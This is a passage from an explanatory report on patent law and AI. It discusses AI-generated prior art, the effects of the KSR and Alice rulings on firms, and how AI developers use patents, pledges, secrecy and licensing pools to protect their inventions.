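He also describes how a publisher might reply. The court in *Blue Calypso* noted that Groupon had no evidence that "any combination of search words" would have led to the report. A publisher could argue from this that any successful search is enough, and could post a second database with a working search query for every entry. Section 102 also covers inventions "otherwise available to the public", a phrase that Congress added in 2011 and courts have hardly interpreted. Villasenor doubts that the phrase covers everything online, since a page posted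 for an hour would then count as prior art.

The argument about searching is likely to weaken as search improves. A keyword search may miss a paragraph that an AI system finds from a plain description of the problem, and Villasenor himself says better search could change a document's status. Courts would then have to rely on his requirement of human understanding, which section 102 doesn't mention. That requirement would also be hard to apply, because an engineer might have read one useful entry without leaving any record. Patent scholar Dennis Crouch (2024) doesn't mind that a machine wrote a document if it advanced the field, but he worries that masses of senseless publications will clog the patent system.

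### Rai's requirement of a plausible use

Rai would judge a document by its content, whoever wrote it. She proposes counting it as prior art only if it identifies a specific, scientifically plausible use for what it describes. She worries that companies won't pay for careful research if somebody's untested guess has already made a patent impossible. She would also raise the standard for patents, though she accepts that the two standards need not be identical, since there may be reason to favour the public domain slightly.

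Her rule would exclude most of Reben's output and bare lists of molecules. It would exclude few entries in the list of seals, because published tests already show that each of the 400 additives slows the ageing of rubber, which makes a use in pump seals plausible for almost any pair. A good language model could also write a plausible use next to every molecule in a list. To exclude such text, courts would have to require some reasoning or evidence for the particular entry, as Rai would for patents.

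The table applies the three approaches to text published before the seal maker's filing date.

| Published text that mentions A with B | Current American law | Villasenor | Rai |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random paragraph, mostly nonsense | Doubtful, because it is hard to find | Not prior art | Not prior art |
| A searchable list of all 79,800 pairs, which nobody has read | Unsettled | Not prior art | Possibly prior art |
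| A model's sound explanation of why A and B should work together, unread in a huge database | Unsettled | Not prior art | Prior art |
| The same explanation, checked by an engineer and published on a well-known technical site | Prior art | Prior art | Prior art |

Villasenor and Rai differ most clearly on the third case. If workers could easily find the explanation and would have reason to believe it, a patent on the seal would take away something the public already had. Rai's approach seems better in that situation, but Villasenor's protects more against long lists of combinations that are all plausible.

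### Defensive publication and flooding

Companies have long published inventions to keep others from patenting them. Suppose a pump manufacturer develops a better way to fit its seals but doesn't think a patent is worth the cost. If it keeps the method secret, a rival may later patent it and demand royalties or sue. If it publishes a clear description, nobody who invents the method afterwards should be able to get a valid patent on it. Companies can publish through services such as IP.com and Google's Technical Disclosure Commons.

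Such defensive publication mainly helps the company that wants to use its own method, but it also helps competitors, who can copy the method for free. The public gets a usable description. The company gives up its secret and, in most countries, any chance of patenting the method. It also remains exposed to patents that others applied for earlier. The main losers are later inventors of the same method, who had little claim to a reward for something already public.

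Flooding has different effects from ordinary defensive publication because the publisher doesn't intend to use most of what it publishes and may not know what is in it. It helps people who oppose patents in general and manufacturers that would rather copy products than pay royalties. It hurts inventors who do the expensive work of finding out which possibilities are any good, and it gives the public little usable knowledge. AI makes the two practices harder to tell apart, since a company could publish one method it uses along with 10,000 machine-written variations. Sterne Kessler warns that established disclosure services could be used for flooding.

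Flooding could also help a company get patents for itself. American law disregards an inventor's own disclosures from the year before filing when judging that inventor's application, but still counts them against everyone else. Villasenor describes how a company could train a model on the literature of one field, publish an enormous database of its output, and then search the database for valuable inventions to patent within a year of publishing it. Storage would be cheap. In late 2023, Microsoft offered a cloud service with about two terabytes of temporary storage for around $460 a month.

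The plan works only if the database counts as prior art. It also fails in countries without a similar grace period, and it may fail in the United States because a human must have conceived the invention. An employee who first notices an invention months after the company's model published it would have difficulty claiming to have conceived it.

### What the USPTO has asked and decided

The USPTO's 2024 request for comments included five questions on AI-generated prior art. The Office asked whether section 102 requires a human author, and whether a document's status should depend on how much a person contributed to it. It asked how to treat made-up facts, and whether the presumption of enablement should apply to text that nobody has reviewed. It also asked whether anyone who submits a document they know to be AI-generated should have to say so, and at what point the volume of AI-generated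 documents might become an unfair barrier to patents or make relevant documents too hard to find.

Opinion may have changed since 2019, when most respondents to the Office's first consultation on AI saw no special problem with prior art, though some already mentioned large volumes of machine-made text. The Office has apparently not answered the questions it asked. Its November 2025 guidance, summarised in the USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, concerns who can be an inventor, and no rule on AI-generated prior art seems to have followed by early December 2026. Agilent is the most relevant recent decision, although it concerned a company's patent application, not machine-made text.

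For now, patent examiners are unlikely to cite a database on an obscure website against many applicants. The USPTO's pilot programme for AI searches, for example, covers only patents and published patent applications, according to IPWatchdog. Examiners would be more likely to find machine-written inventions filed as patent applications, which remain prior art after publication even if the applicant abandons them, but filing fees make this much more expensive than running a website. Reben's paragraphs may matter sooner in court, where a company accused of infringing a valuable patent can afford to search all 570 million of them.

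## Two earlier rises in the bar and what firms did

Nobody has yet observed how firms respond when AI raises the bar for patents, because courts have barely started to decide whether the skilled person has AI. But two of the several U.S. Supreme Court rulings that have made patents harder to get or keep since 2007 offer a useful comparison. In 2007, *KSR* made it easier to prove that an invention was obvious. In 2014, *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* narrowed what software companies can patent. Researchers have mostly counted court decisions to study *KSR*, but for *Alice* they have also measured what happened to companies.

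### Court decisions after KSR

*The Federal Circuit's New Obviousness Jurisprudence* (Rantanen, 2013) recounts a disagreement between two prominent patent scholars about the effect of KSR. Rebecca Eisenberg expected the Federal Circuit to change how it described obviousness but not how it decided cases. Harold Wegner expected the outcomes of cases to change, and for at least the first few years they did.

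In *Cycles of Obviousness*, Holte and Sichelman (2019) tried to collect every relevant American court decision from 2003 to 2013. They found 319 opinions from district courts, where patent lawsuits begin, and 192 from the Federal Circuit. The share of district court opinions that found a patent obvious rose from 27 percent before KSR to 46 percent afterwards. It rose in every field of technology, and most for electrical and mechanical inventions. At the Federal Circuit the share rose by only about 8 percentage points.

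These figures could mislead if KSR changed which disputes reached a judge, for example by encouraging defendants to argue obviousness in weaker cases. Holte and Sichelman found little sign of that. Judges decided about ten obviousness disputes for every thousand patent lawsuits, both before and after the ruling. Defendants had apparently already been raising the argument in most cases.

The size of the change also depends on the starting point. Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, argued that before KSR the Federal Circuit had treated almost nothing as obvious. If so, the ruling may have ended an unusually lenient period more than it set a new level of strictness. The Federal Circuit had also started finding more patents obvious before the ruling, in mid-2006, when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and most observers expected it to reject the lower court's rule.

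*Studying Nonobviousness* (Rantanen, Kriz and Matthews, 2022) follows the Federal Circuit's decisions through 2019. Between May 2012 and the end of 2019, the court found patents obvious in 93 appeals from district courts and non-obvious in 97. Most of the 93 came before 2016. The table gives the share of district court findings that the Federal Circuit upheld.

| What the district court had found | 1997 to mid-2006 | First five years after KSR | May 2012 to 2019 |
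|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 56% | 82% | 78% |
| Non-obvious | 71% | 65% | 83% |

By the last period, patent owners who had won in the district court were more likely to keep their win on appeal than they had been before KSR. One likely reason is that challengers had found a better place to attack patents, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which they have been able to ask for a review since 2012. A review normally ends within eighteen months of the Board agreeing to hear the case, and the challenger only has to show that the patent is more likely than not to be invalid, while a court requires clear and convincing evidence. The Federal Circuit wrote 4 opinions on obviousness in appeals from the USPTO in 2007 and 68 in 2019. In appeals from district courts, it wrote 18 in both years. If the Board dealt with many of the weakest patents, trial judges would have been left with stronger ones.

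The effective bar depends on the procedure as well as on the skilled person. In an AI case, a challenger who has to prove that a whole trade was using a certain model in 2026 will find that easier before the Board than in court.

Researchers know less about how KSR affected examiners. Patently-O's *The Third Way* (2026) charts the share of applications that examiners allowed from 2005 to 2025. But changes in office policy and in the applications themselves also affect that share, so the chart can't isolate the effect of one ruling. None of these studies measured whether companies did more or less research because of KSR.

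### Measuring what Alice took away

Alice Corp. owned patents on a computerised scheme for settling financial trades through an intermediary. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was an abstract idea, which nobody can patent, and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable.

The ruling was about what kinds of things can be patented, not obviousness, but it had a similar practical effect because companies lost protection they had expected to have. In *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2024) report that examiners cited Alice in rejecting 36.2 percent of the commerce and data processing applications filed in 2013. They estimate that the ruling led to at least 3,237 fewer patents a year.

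To find out which companies had lost protection, Acikalin and colleagues first estimated which existing patents a court would probably no longer uphold. They trained a language model, Longformer, on most of a set of 33,734 applications that examiners had rejected because of Alice, along with granted patents from the same technical classes. The model then classified 111,420 (about 17 percent) of 642,678 patents granted before the ruling as likely to fail if challenged.

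In a test where a third of the applications had been rejected, the model correctly classified about 80 percent as granted or rejected. Guessing that every application had been granted would have been right 67 percent of the time.

For each company, Acikalin and colleagues multiplied each patent's value by its probability of failing, added up the results and divided the total by the company's yearly sales. Suppose a company has yearly sales of $100 million and two patents, one worth $10 million with an 80 percent chance of failing and the other worth $20 million with a 10 percent chance. The company's exposure is (8 + 2) / 100, or 0.1. The researchers made a second version of the measure that used later citations to estimate how much each patent mattered.

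The study compared 2011–2013 with 2015–2017 for 3,402 publicly listed companies. Of these, 1,020 had patents in the affected areas, and the rest competed with them. If exposed companies changed more than the others after 2014, Alice was a plausible cause. The study counted a company as "small" if it had fewer assets than the median among its close competitors, but even the small companies were big enough to be listed.

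### Small companies lost more

The table shows the estimated effect of a one standard deviation increase in exposure, using the version based on patent values.

| Outcome after Alice | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patents relative to sales | Down 68% | Down 51% |
| R&D relative to sales | Up 93% | No significant change |
| Venture capital for new competitors, relative to the company's sales | Up 105% | Up by less |
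| Operating margin | Down 30.9 percentage points | No significant change |
| Market value relative to book value | Down 13% | No significant change |
| Mentions of non-disclosure agreements in annual reports | Up 45.6% | No significant change |
| Patent lawsuits against them | Weak signs of an increase | Down |

Large companies gained a little. Their sales growth rose by 1.2 percentage points, and they faced fewer lawsuits from both competitors and patent trolls. Acikalin and colleagues also list higher market values as a gain in their summary, but the estimated increase was too uncertain to rule out chance.

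They think large companies did better because they had the money, staff and other patents to defend their markets. A large company could also copy a small rival's technology instead of buying the rival. Large companies did spend about 19 percent less, relative to sales, on buying firms with patents. Exposed small companies' products also became more similar to their rivals' products.

The rise in small companies' R&D is the most surprising result, because economists usually expect weaker protection to discourage research. Acikalin and colleagues suggest that these companies were trying to escape the new competition by developing products that would again differ from their rivals'. In Hunt's model, a higher bar could also draw more firms into an industry, which fits the increase in venture capital. But each firm's research effort stayed the same in that model, whereas the small companies here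 seem to have done more research for less profit.

The percentages probably exaggerate the changes. R&D, venture capital and the exposure measure are all divided by sales, and some small companies sell very little, so modest amounts of money can produce very large ratios. R&D is also an expense in company accounts, so some of the fall in operating margins may reflect the extra research rather than damage from competition. Market value relative to book value doesn't depend on sales, and its decline also suggests that small companies were worse off. Random exposure scores produced no such effects, which makes it less likely that the method created the effects found with the real scores.

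The exact numbers may also change. The study is due to appear in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, and *Welcome to the ACHP Data Library*, by Acikalin and Caskurlu, now provides exposure scores from a newer language model.

It is unclear whether the extra research benefited the public. Patent counts can't show this, because companies had less reason to patent their inventions. The study also leaves out small companies that never went public, except as new competitors that received venture capital, so a start-up that failed to raise money because it had no patent would not appear in the data.

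### What others do once a patent is gone

A stricter bar also affects people who want to build on an invention. If a patent discourages them, removing it should lead to more follow-on work. Simply comparing valid with invalid patents won't show whether it does, because judges may be more likely to strike down patents in fields that were already growing or shrinking.

Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, dealt with this problem by using the random assignment of judges at the Federal Circuit. Some judges strike down patents more readily than others, so one of two similar patents can be struck down because it happened to get stricter judges. The difference in later work can then be attributed to the loss of the patent. They measured that work by counting how often later patents cited the disputed one.

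After a patent was struck down, citations to it rose by 50 percent on average. The increase appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It came entirely from cases where a large company lost its patent and small firms then built on the invention.

This result is compatible with the harm to small companies after Alice, because a small company can be harmed by losing its own patents and helped when a large competitor loses one. Alice did both at once, and the small companies in that study were selected because their own patents were exposed to the ruling. Galasso and Schankerman also studied the loss of individual patents, which gave others in the field no reason to expect that future patents would be harder to get.

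A judge's strictness can change the outcome only in fairly close cases, so the 50 percent figure applies to patents near the borderline. That makes it more relevant here, because a moderate rise in the bar would mainly affect borderline inventions. Citations are an imperfect measure, though, because they miss unpatented research and don't show whether the later inventions were any good.

The economists Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams reached a different result for human genes in a 2019 study. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications with later research and product development. A simple comparison would have been misleading because patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them. Sampat and Williams therefore made two more careful comparisons, one of which made use of some examiners granting patents more readily than others.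 They found that patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on work.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Galasso and Schankerman also found no effect in drugs or chemicals. The maker of a complicated electronic product may need permission from many patent owners, any of whom can block the product by refusing. Work on a single gene may involve fewer negotiations, and academic researchers may pay little attention to patents. These explanations are plausible, but neither study proves them. The evidence does suggest that removing patents would increase follow-on work more in electronics than in medicine.

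Both studies are limited as evidence about a permanently higher bar. When a court strikes down a patent, the description of the invention stays public, and many refused gene applications were public too. If companies instead expect a refusal and never apply, competitors are free to use the invention but may not know that it exists.

### Do companies turn to secrecy?

Many companies relied on secrecy more than on patents long before Alice. In 1994, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked managers of 1,478 American industrial research laboratories how they protected their innovations. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh published the results in 2000. The table shows the average share of innovations for which managers considered each method effective.

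| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

The categories overlap because a company can use several methods for one innovation. Patents were more effective in drugs and medical equipment, where they worked for around half of new products.

The closest modern counterpart is a 2023 study by Filippo Mezzanotti and Timothy Simcoe, who used official surveys of American firms from 2008 to 2015. Firms still rated patents as less important than trade secrets, trademarks and copyright. Relatively few firms held patents, but those firms did the overwhelming share of research. The data are too old to show any effect of generative AI.

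These surveys suggest that a higher bar would change little for many inventions, because their owners would have kept them secret anyway. But they don't show how many patented inventions would become secrets if patents were unavailable. Alice provides better evidence on that question, but it is still rather thin. Acikalin and colleagues counted paragraphs in annual reports that mentioned non-disclosure agreements, not the agreements themselves. A company that had lost its patents might simply have written more about legal risks. In the summary of their 2022 version, they said that small companies "have their employees sign more nondisclosure agreements", which is a stronger claim than this measure supports.

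Still, the increase was large and occurred only among the small companies, which also reported more risk to their intellectual property. Mentions of non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival, did not rise significantly. So the small companies seem to have tried harder to protect information than to stop employees from leaving.

### What rivals learn from published applications

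More secrecy would matter less if nobody learned anything from patents, and a change in American law offers a way to test whether people do. Before the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the USPTO kept applications confidential until it granted a patent. Under the act, it began publishing most of them after eighteen months.

In a 2023 paper, Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu studied the effects by comparing American patents with European patents on the same inventions, since Europe already required early publication. After the change, other inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer firms were unknowingly working on the same thing. Firms in fields where the USPTO had been especially slow to grant patents gained the most from early publication, and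 they increased their R&D by about 4 percent for each standard deviation of extra delay.

That is fairly good evidence that companies learn from their rivals' applications and waste less effort when they see them early. A higher bar could reduce this benefit if it led companies to stop applying. The loss would be greatest for processes, which are easier to keep secret than products.

Publication can also weaken competition. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (2024) presents evidence that firms cooperated more and charged higher markups after a reform made patent applications widely accessible. Some firms began to patent more, but the share of patents on non-disruptive inventions rose substantially. In the paper's theory, some firms rely more on secrecy for disruptive technologies. If so, published applications already underrepresent the most important inventions, and rivals would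 lose somewhat less information from a fall in applications than the size of the fall suggests.

### When AI raises the bar

KSR and Alice both changed how courts treated patents that companies already held. Assuming that the skilled person uses AI would also raise the bar, but it should not weaken old patents, because judges assess obviousness as of the filing date. Companies would therefore lose protection gradually, as old patents expired and new applications failed, whereas some lost much of theirs suddenly after Alice.

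This makes the Alice estimates a poor guide to the size or speed of the effect, though they are more useful as a warning about who might lose. A small company with one main product still depends heavily on its next patent, while a large one can rely on its sales network, other products and older patents. The gap between them could be wider than after Alice if large companies also have better models or more private data.

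Alice also did not change the cost of inventing. With AI, a small company could respond to the loss of patents by developing new products more cheaply, but so could its competitors. The company's R&D spending might even fall while it invented more. If future researchers used spending to measure innovation, as researchers did for Alice, they could mistake cheaper research for less research.

Companies may also find secrecy less useful than they did after Alice in 2014, when some small companies turned to non-disclosure agreements. These agreements bind employees and business partners who know a secret, but they don't stop a rival with a capable model from solving the same problem or working out how a finished product was made. Secrets that depend on private data or years of experience in a plant should be safer.

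Logan Emery, who helped build Döttling and colleagues' model of AI-generated output, is more optimistic about life without patents. Emery argues that as AI improves, firms that now depend on patents may need them less, which could make the patent system obsolete. That is plausible where AI cuts the cost of inventing faster than it cuts the profits from lead time. The evidence from Alice gives reason to doubt that small companies would manage easily without patents, though the companies affected by Alice did not see the fall in costs that Emery expects from AI.

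The findings on follow-on work probably carry over better, at least in direction. In computers and electronics, fewer patents for large companies should leave small firms more room to build on those companies' inventions, and AI would make that work cheaper. In drugs, neither Galasso and Schankerman nor Sampat and Williams give much reason to expect such a benefit, and firms would still have to pay for trials. Any benefit also requires that others can find out about the invention. If companies stop filing patent applications, it will depend on what others can learn from the product or rediscover with their own models.

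Measuring the effect of an AI-raised bar will be harder than measuring the effect of Alice, because the bar rises as the tools spread. Patenting in a field may fall because companies expect refusals, or because cheap invention makes patents less valuable to them. To separate these causes, researchers would need two fields that adopted similar tools at about the same time, with courts taking the tools into account in only one, and no court has yet created that comparison.

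## How AI developers protect their own inventions

Google patented the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, but has apparently never sued anyone for using it. OpenAI and Anthropic hold few patents and seem to rely mostly on secrecy and lead time. A stricter obviousness test would therefore affect them less than it would affect a drug company, although patents still matter for some of what they make.

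### The transformer patents

In June 2017, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues described the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. This network translated text using a mechanism called self-attention. For each word, it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of the other words to estimate how relevant each one is, then blends their values in those proportions. Earlier networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once. The original transformer had an encoder, which reads the text to be translated, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Most large language models now use only a decoder.

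Google had filed its first patent application twenty days before the paper came out, so nobody could cite the paper against it. The resulting patent, from 2019, is roughly limited to models with both an encoder and a decoder. The LessWrong discussion *Is the current legal situation with patents different?* repeats the common belief that Google's patent therefore doesn't cover OpenAI's GPT models, but Google later got other patents. The second, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), begins with a claim to a decoder that applies self-attention to the earlier positions in its output. The claim doesn't mention an encoder, but it requires the decoder to receive a representation of every part of the input. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's handling of a prompt fits that wording.

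Google filed separately for patents on models without an encoder. *Attention-based decoder-only sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) claims a method that joins the input to the output written so far, runs both through self-attention layers and picks the next piece of text. Chatbots broadly work this way, though the claims the USPTO granted may be narrower than those in the application. Trea's *Ryan Sepassi*, a list of one inventor's patents, dates the first two grants to January 2023 and January 2024. A similar list, Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot*, includes another from 2025.

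| Date | Google's patents | Models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | First transformer filing | |
| June 2017 | | Google's researchers publish the transformer |
| October 2017 | First decoder-only filing | |
| June 2018 | | OpenAI releases its first GPT model |
| July 2020 | Second transformer patent granted | OpenAI has just begun selling access to GPT-3 |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
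| January 2023 | First decoder-only patent granted | |

A patent's owner can sue for infringement only after the patent office has granted it. OpenAI had been building decoder-only models for more than four years by the time Google held a patent written specifically for them. Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race* describes how ChatGPT then took Google by surprise, although Google had invented the underlying design.

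Google's transformer patents should last until about 2038, so it could still enforce them. *Google LLC*, an entry in Stanford Law School's database of patent lawsuits, lists one case in which Google asserted a patent, against the speaker maker Sonos, and 81 in which others accused Google. Google doesn't seem to have explained why it hasn't enforced the transformer patents. It may fear countersuits from companies with large patent portfolios, such as Microsoft, and it is also an investor in Anthropic, a major user of transformer models.

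Google might also lose the patents if it sued. The examiner of the second patent cited six earlier papers, including one from March 2017 on a "self-attentive" way to represent sentences, and still found the invention non-obvious. A defendant with billions of dollars at stake would search much harder for earlier work. But AI's later progress would not help the defendant, because the skilled person would be a researcher in 2017.

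### Who files, and for what

The number of patents varies greatly between developers. The table combines three counts, the first from Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), which used data from the firm IFI Claims. The other two are from *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), by the consultancy PatentVest. A patent family is a group of filings for the same invention.

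| Developer | US AI applications in 2025 (Axios) | Generative-AI patents worldwide, to late 2025 (WIPO) | All patent families owned, July 2026 (PatentVest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 671 | 1,083 families | Not counted |
| Microsoft | 585 | 865 families | Not counted |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 filings | 69 |
| Anthropic | 7 | Not given | About 17 |
| xAI | None | Not given | Not counted |
| DeepSeek | None | Not given | Not counted |

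These counts lag behind companies' filings because patent offices normally publish applications after eighteen months. Most applications filed during 2025 were still confidential when Axios reported its figures in July 2026, so the figures probably describe applications that became public in 2025. "None" therefore means that no application was public. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may also have filed only in China.

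Chinese companies as a group file far more patent applications than American companies. WIPO counts over 43,000 generative-AI patent families from China published in 2024 and 2025, and lists the internet companies Tencent and Baidu among the largest holders. But most Chinese applicants file only in China, so those patents don't stop anyone from using the inventions in the United States or Europe.

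OpenAI filed no patent applications before mid-2022. PatentVest found that OpenAI had filed 49 of its 69 patent families itself and acquired the rest with two companies, the chip start-up Rain and the database company Rockset. OpenAI's own filings mostly cover features that a competitor can see and copy, such as editing a document inside ChatGPT or letting an agent click around a screen. It applied for the patent on its Canvas writing tool three days before launching the tool. Another application includes the automatic 50 percent discount that customers get when they send the same text again.

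The consultancy PatentVest concludes that OpenAI patents its products but not its science, which the company either keeps secret or has already published. This is broadly right, but PatentVest's own classification includes six filings on training, scaling and safety, which it calls the "model factory". One of OpenAI's patents on computer use also covers a training method, in which a small model labels large amounts of video with the clicks and keystrokes that probably occurred, and a second model learns from the result. Anthropic's patents follow a similar pattern. It bought nearly all of them, including some that were originally IBM's, and the one family it seems to have filed itself covers an agent that uses a computer.

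Google DeepMind patents training methods. Its 2025 entries in the patent database IPqwery include a method for training models with rewards and averaging their weights, and another for selecting training examples. Researchers elsewhere in Google have sometimes used defensive publication instead. For example, Ding and Soricut (2019) published a variant of the transformer on the Technical Disclosure Commons in *Sequence Transduction Neural Networks With Localized Self-Attention*.

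### Promises not to sue

In October 2024, OpenAI promised to use its patents only defensively. According to its *Our approach to patents* (2025), the promise applies only to those who don't bring or threaten claims against the company, help others do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The patent law firm MBHB objects in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that these exceptions are very broad. A competitor that takes customers from OpenAI arguably harms it, and so could lose the promise's protection.

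It is also unclear whether anyone could enforce OpenAI's patent pledge. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh doubts that the pledge has legal backing and points out that OpenAI can still sue over copyright, trade secrets and breach of contract. Courts have little experience with such pledges. The article *OpenAI's patent pledge* describes a recent English dispute between Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech as the first in which a court analysed such a pledge.

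A newer arrangement, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), uses an actual licence. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech launched it in April 2026. Members may use one another's patents on foundation models, which are large general models that other products are built on, and on the supporting software. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the licence is royalty-free and that membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. SAIL started with nine participants, which did not include Google or OpenAI.

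ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* reports that the companies involved have filed or bought over 33,000 patents since 2019, though the licence presumably covers only some of these. SAIL's main worry is that AI patents will end up with patent trolls. If a member sells a patent to one, the other members should still be protected, because a buyer normally takes a patent subject to existing licences. The pool can't protect them from patents that no member ever owned.

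Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, writes that the founders of the patent commons aim to reduce disputes and speed up development. But members share only the right to use inventions, so the commons doesn't reduce secrecy. Anthropic, for example, doesn't have to tell Meta how it trains Claude.

### What developers still publish

OpenAI once published much of its most important work, including research on how models improve with size and on training them with human feedback. Those papers are now prior art against anyone's later patent applications, including OpenAI's. OpenAI had become more guarded by March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design details, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

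The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had also introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. Under such a rule, Google might have held back the transformer paper until the end of 2017. The patent office takes longer than six months to publish an application, but it eventually publishes most of them, whereas a company may never release a paper.

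Meta keeps some models closed and publishes the weights of others. According to Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, it released a closed model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, together with a paper explaining much of the training method.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its design, run it and adapt it, but the weights don't show which data the developer used, in what order, or which experiments failed. Under patent law, a published design is prior art, but a training method becomes prior art only if the developer also describes it.

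Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing a letter in favour of open weights in July 2026. Anthropic had not signed.

### Departing staff and copied answers

Employees who know a company's secret method can take it with them when they leave. One of the transformer's eight inventors joined OpenAI, and another co-founded the AI company Cohere. California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Employees are allowed to take general skill and experience to a new job, but not confidential files or particular secrets. Skill and experience are hard to separate from a secret when the secret is knowing which experiments work.

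Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had lured away xAI's staff to get its secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as finding that xAI had pointed only to eight employees who left "at around the same time". Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) adds that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged theft, or that the former employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

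xAI tried again and lost in June. Asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal, Lin held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that she dismissed the case permanently because another attempt would be "futile". The judge ruled on what xAI had alleged and never held a trial on the facts. Even so, the outcome suggests that a company can't win just by showing that several of its engineers went to the same rival. xAI also brought a separate case against a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, and that kind of claim is easier to make if the company can identify what one person took.

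Rivals can also learn from a model without hiring anyone. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object to competitors doing it. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect distillation that violates their terms of service. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* mentions that in July 2026 the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic.

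Existing law only partly protects developers from competitors who train models on a stronger model's answers. Trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, and every paying customer receives the model's answers. A contract can forbid using the answers this way, but it binds only the customer who accepted it and is hard to enforce abroad. A patent on the stronger model's design wouldn't help much either, because the competitor can train a model of a different design.

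### Eligibility, detection and delay

Courts reject some AI patents as ineligible under *Alice* without considering obviousness. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit considered patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and choose television stations' programmes. Recentive admitted it had not invented a new kind of machine learning. The court held the patents invalid because applying generic machine learning to new data is an abstract idea. Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* stresses that the court left room for patents on technical improvements, and notes some tension between the decision and the USPTO's later, more generous guidance.

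The Office showed that generosity in September 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, which concerned a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. A panel led by the Office's director, John Squires, held that the invention was eligible because it improved how the model itself worked, overturning an earlier finding. But the panel left in place a separate refusal for obviousness. *Recentive* mainly threatens patents on uses of AI, while improvements to the models themselves matter most to frontier developers. Obviousness may become more important for those improvements if the Office stays generous on eligibility.

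Even a valid patent on a training method is hard to enforce. A rival trains its model inside its own data centres, and outsiders can learn little about the training from the finished chatbot. A court can order the rival to hand over records, but the patent owner first needs enough evidence to bring a plausible case. An American patent also generally doesn't cover a training run in another country. These difficulties help explain why OpenAI patents buttons and editing tools, where it can see an infringement on the screen. Publishing a model's weights also carries a legal risk, because a company with a patent on a model's design could prove infringement more easily against Meta's open model than against a closed one.

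Patents also take a long time to obtain compared with the pace of AI. The Canadian patent application for the transformer (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) was filed in May 2018 and published that November, but Canada didn't grant the patent until October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared. In July 2023, Google applied for a patent on a memory-saving method for generating text. In April 2026, Prosecution Insights' *Memory Efficient Sequence Generation Neural Networks* still listed that application at its first rejection, partly for obviousness. Developers replaced their leading models several times in those 33 months.

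Applicants can pay to have a patent granted sooner, so delay is partly their choice. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that OpenAI had received some patents within nine or ten months of filing, at extra cost and with some loss of patent term. A fast patent can be worth having on a feature that customers will use for years, but patenting a training technique that everyone will abandon within a year isn't worth the disclosure it requires.

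These limits probably discourage more filings by OpenAI and Anthropic than the obviousness test does. Google and Microsoft would lose more patents under a stricter test because they apply for so many.

### Where patents still matter

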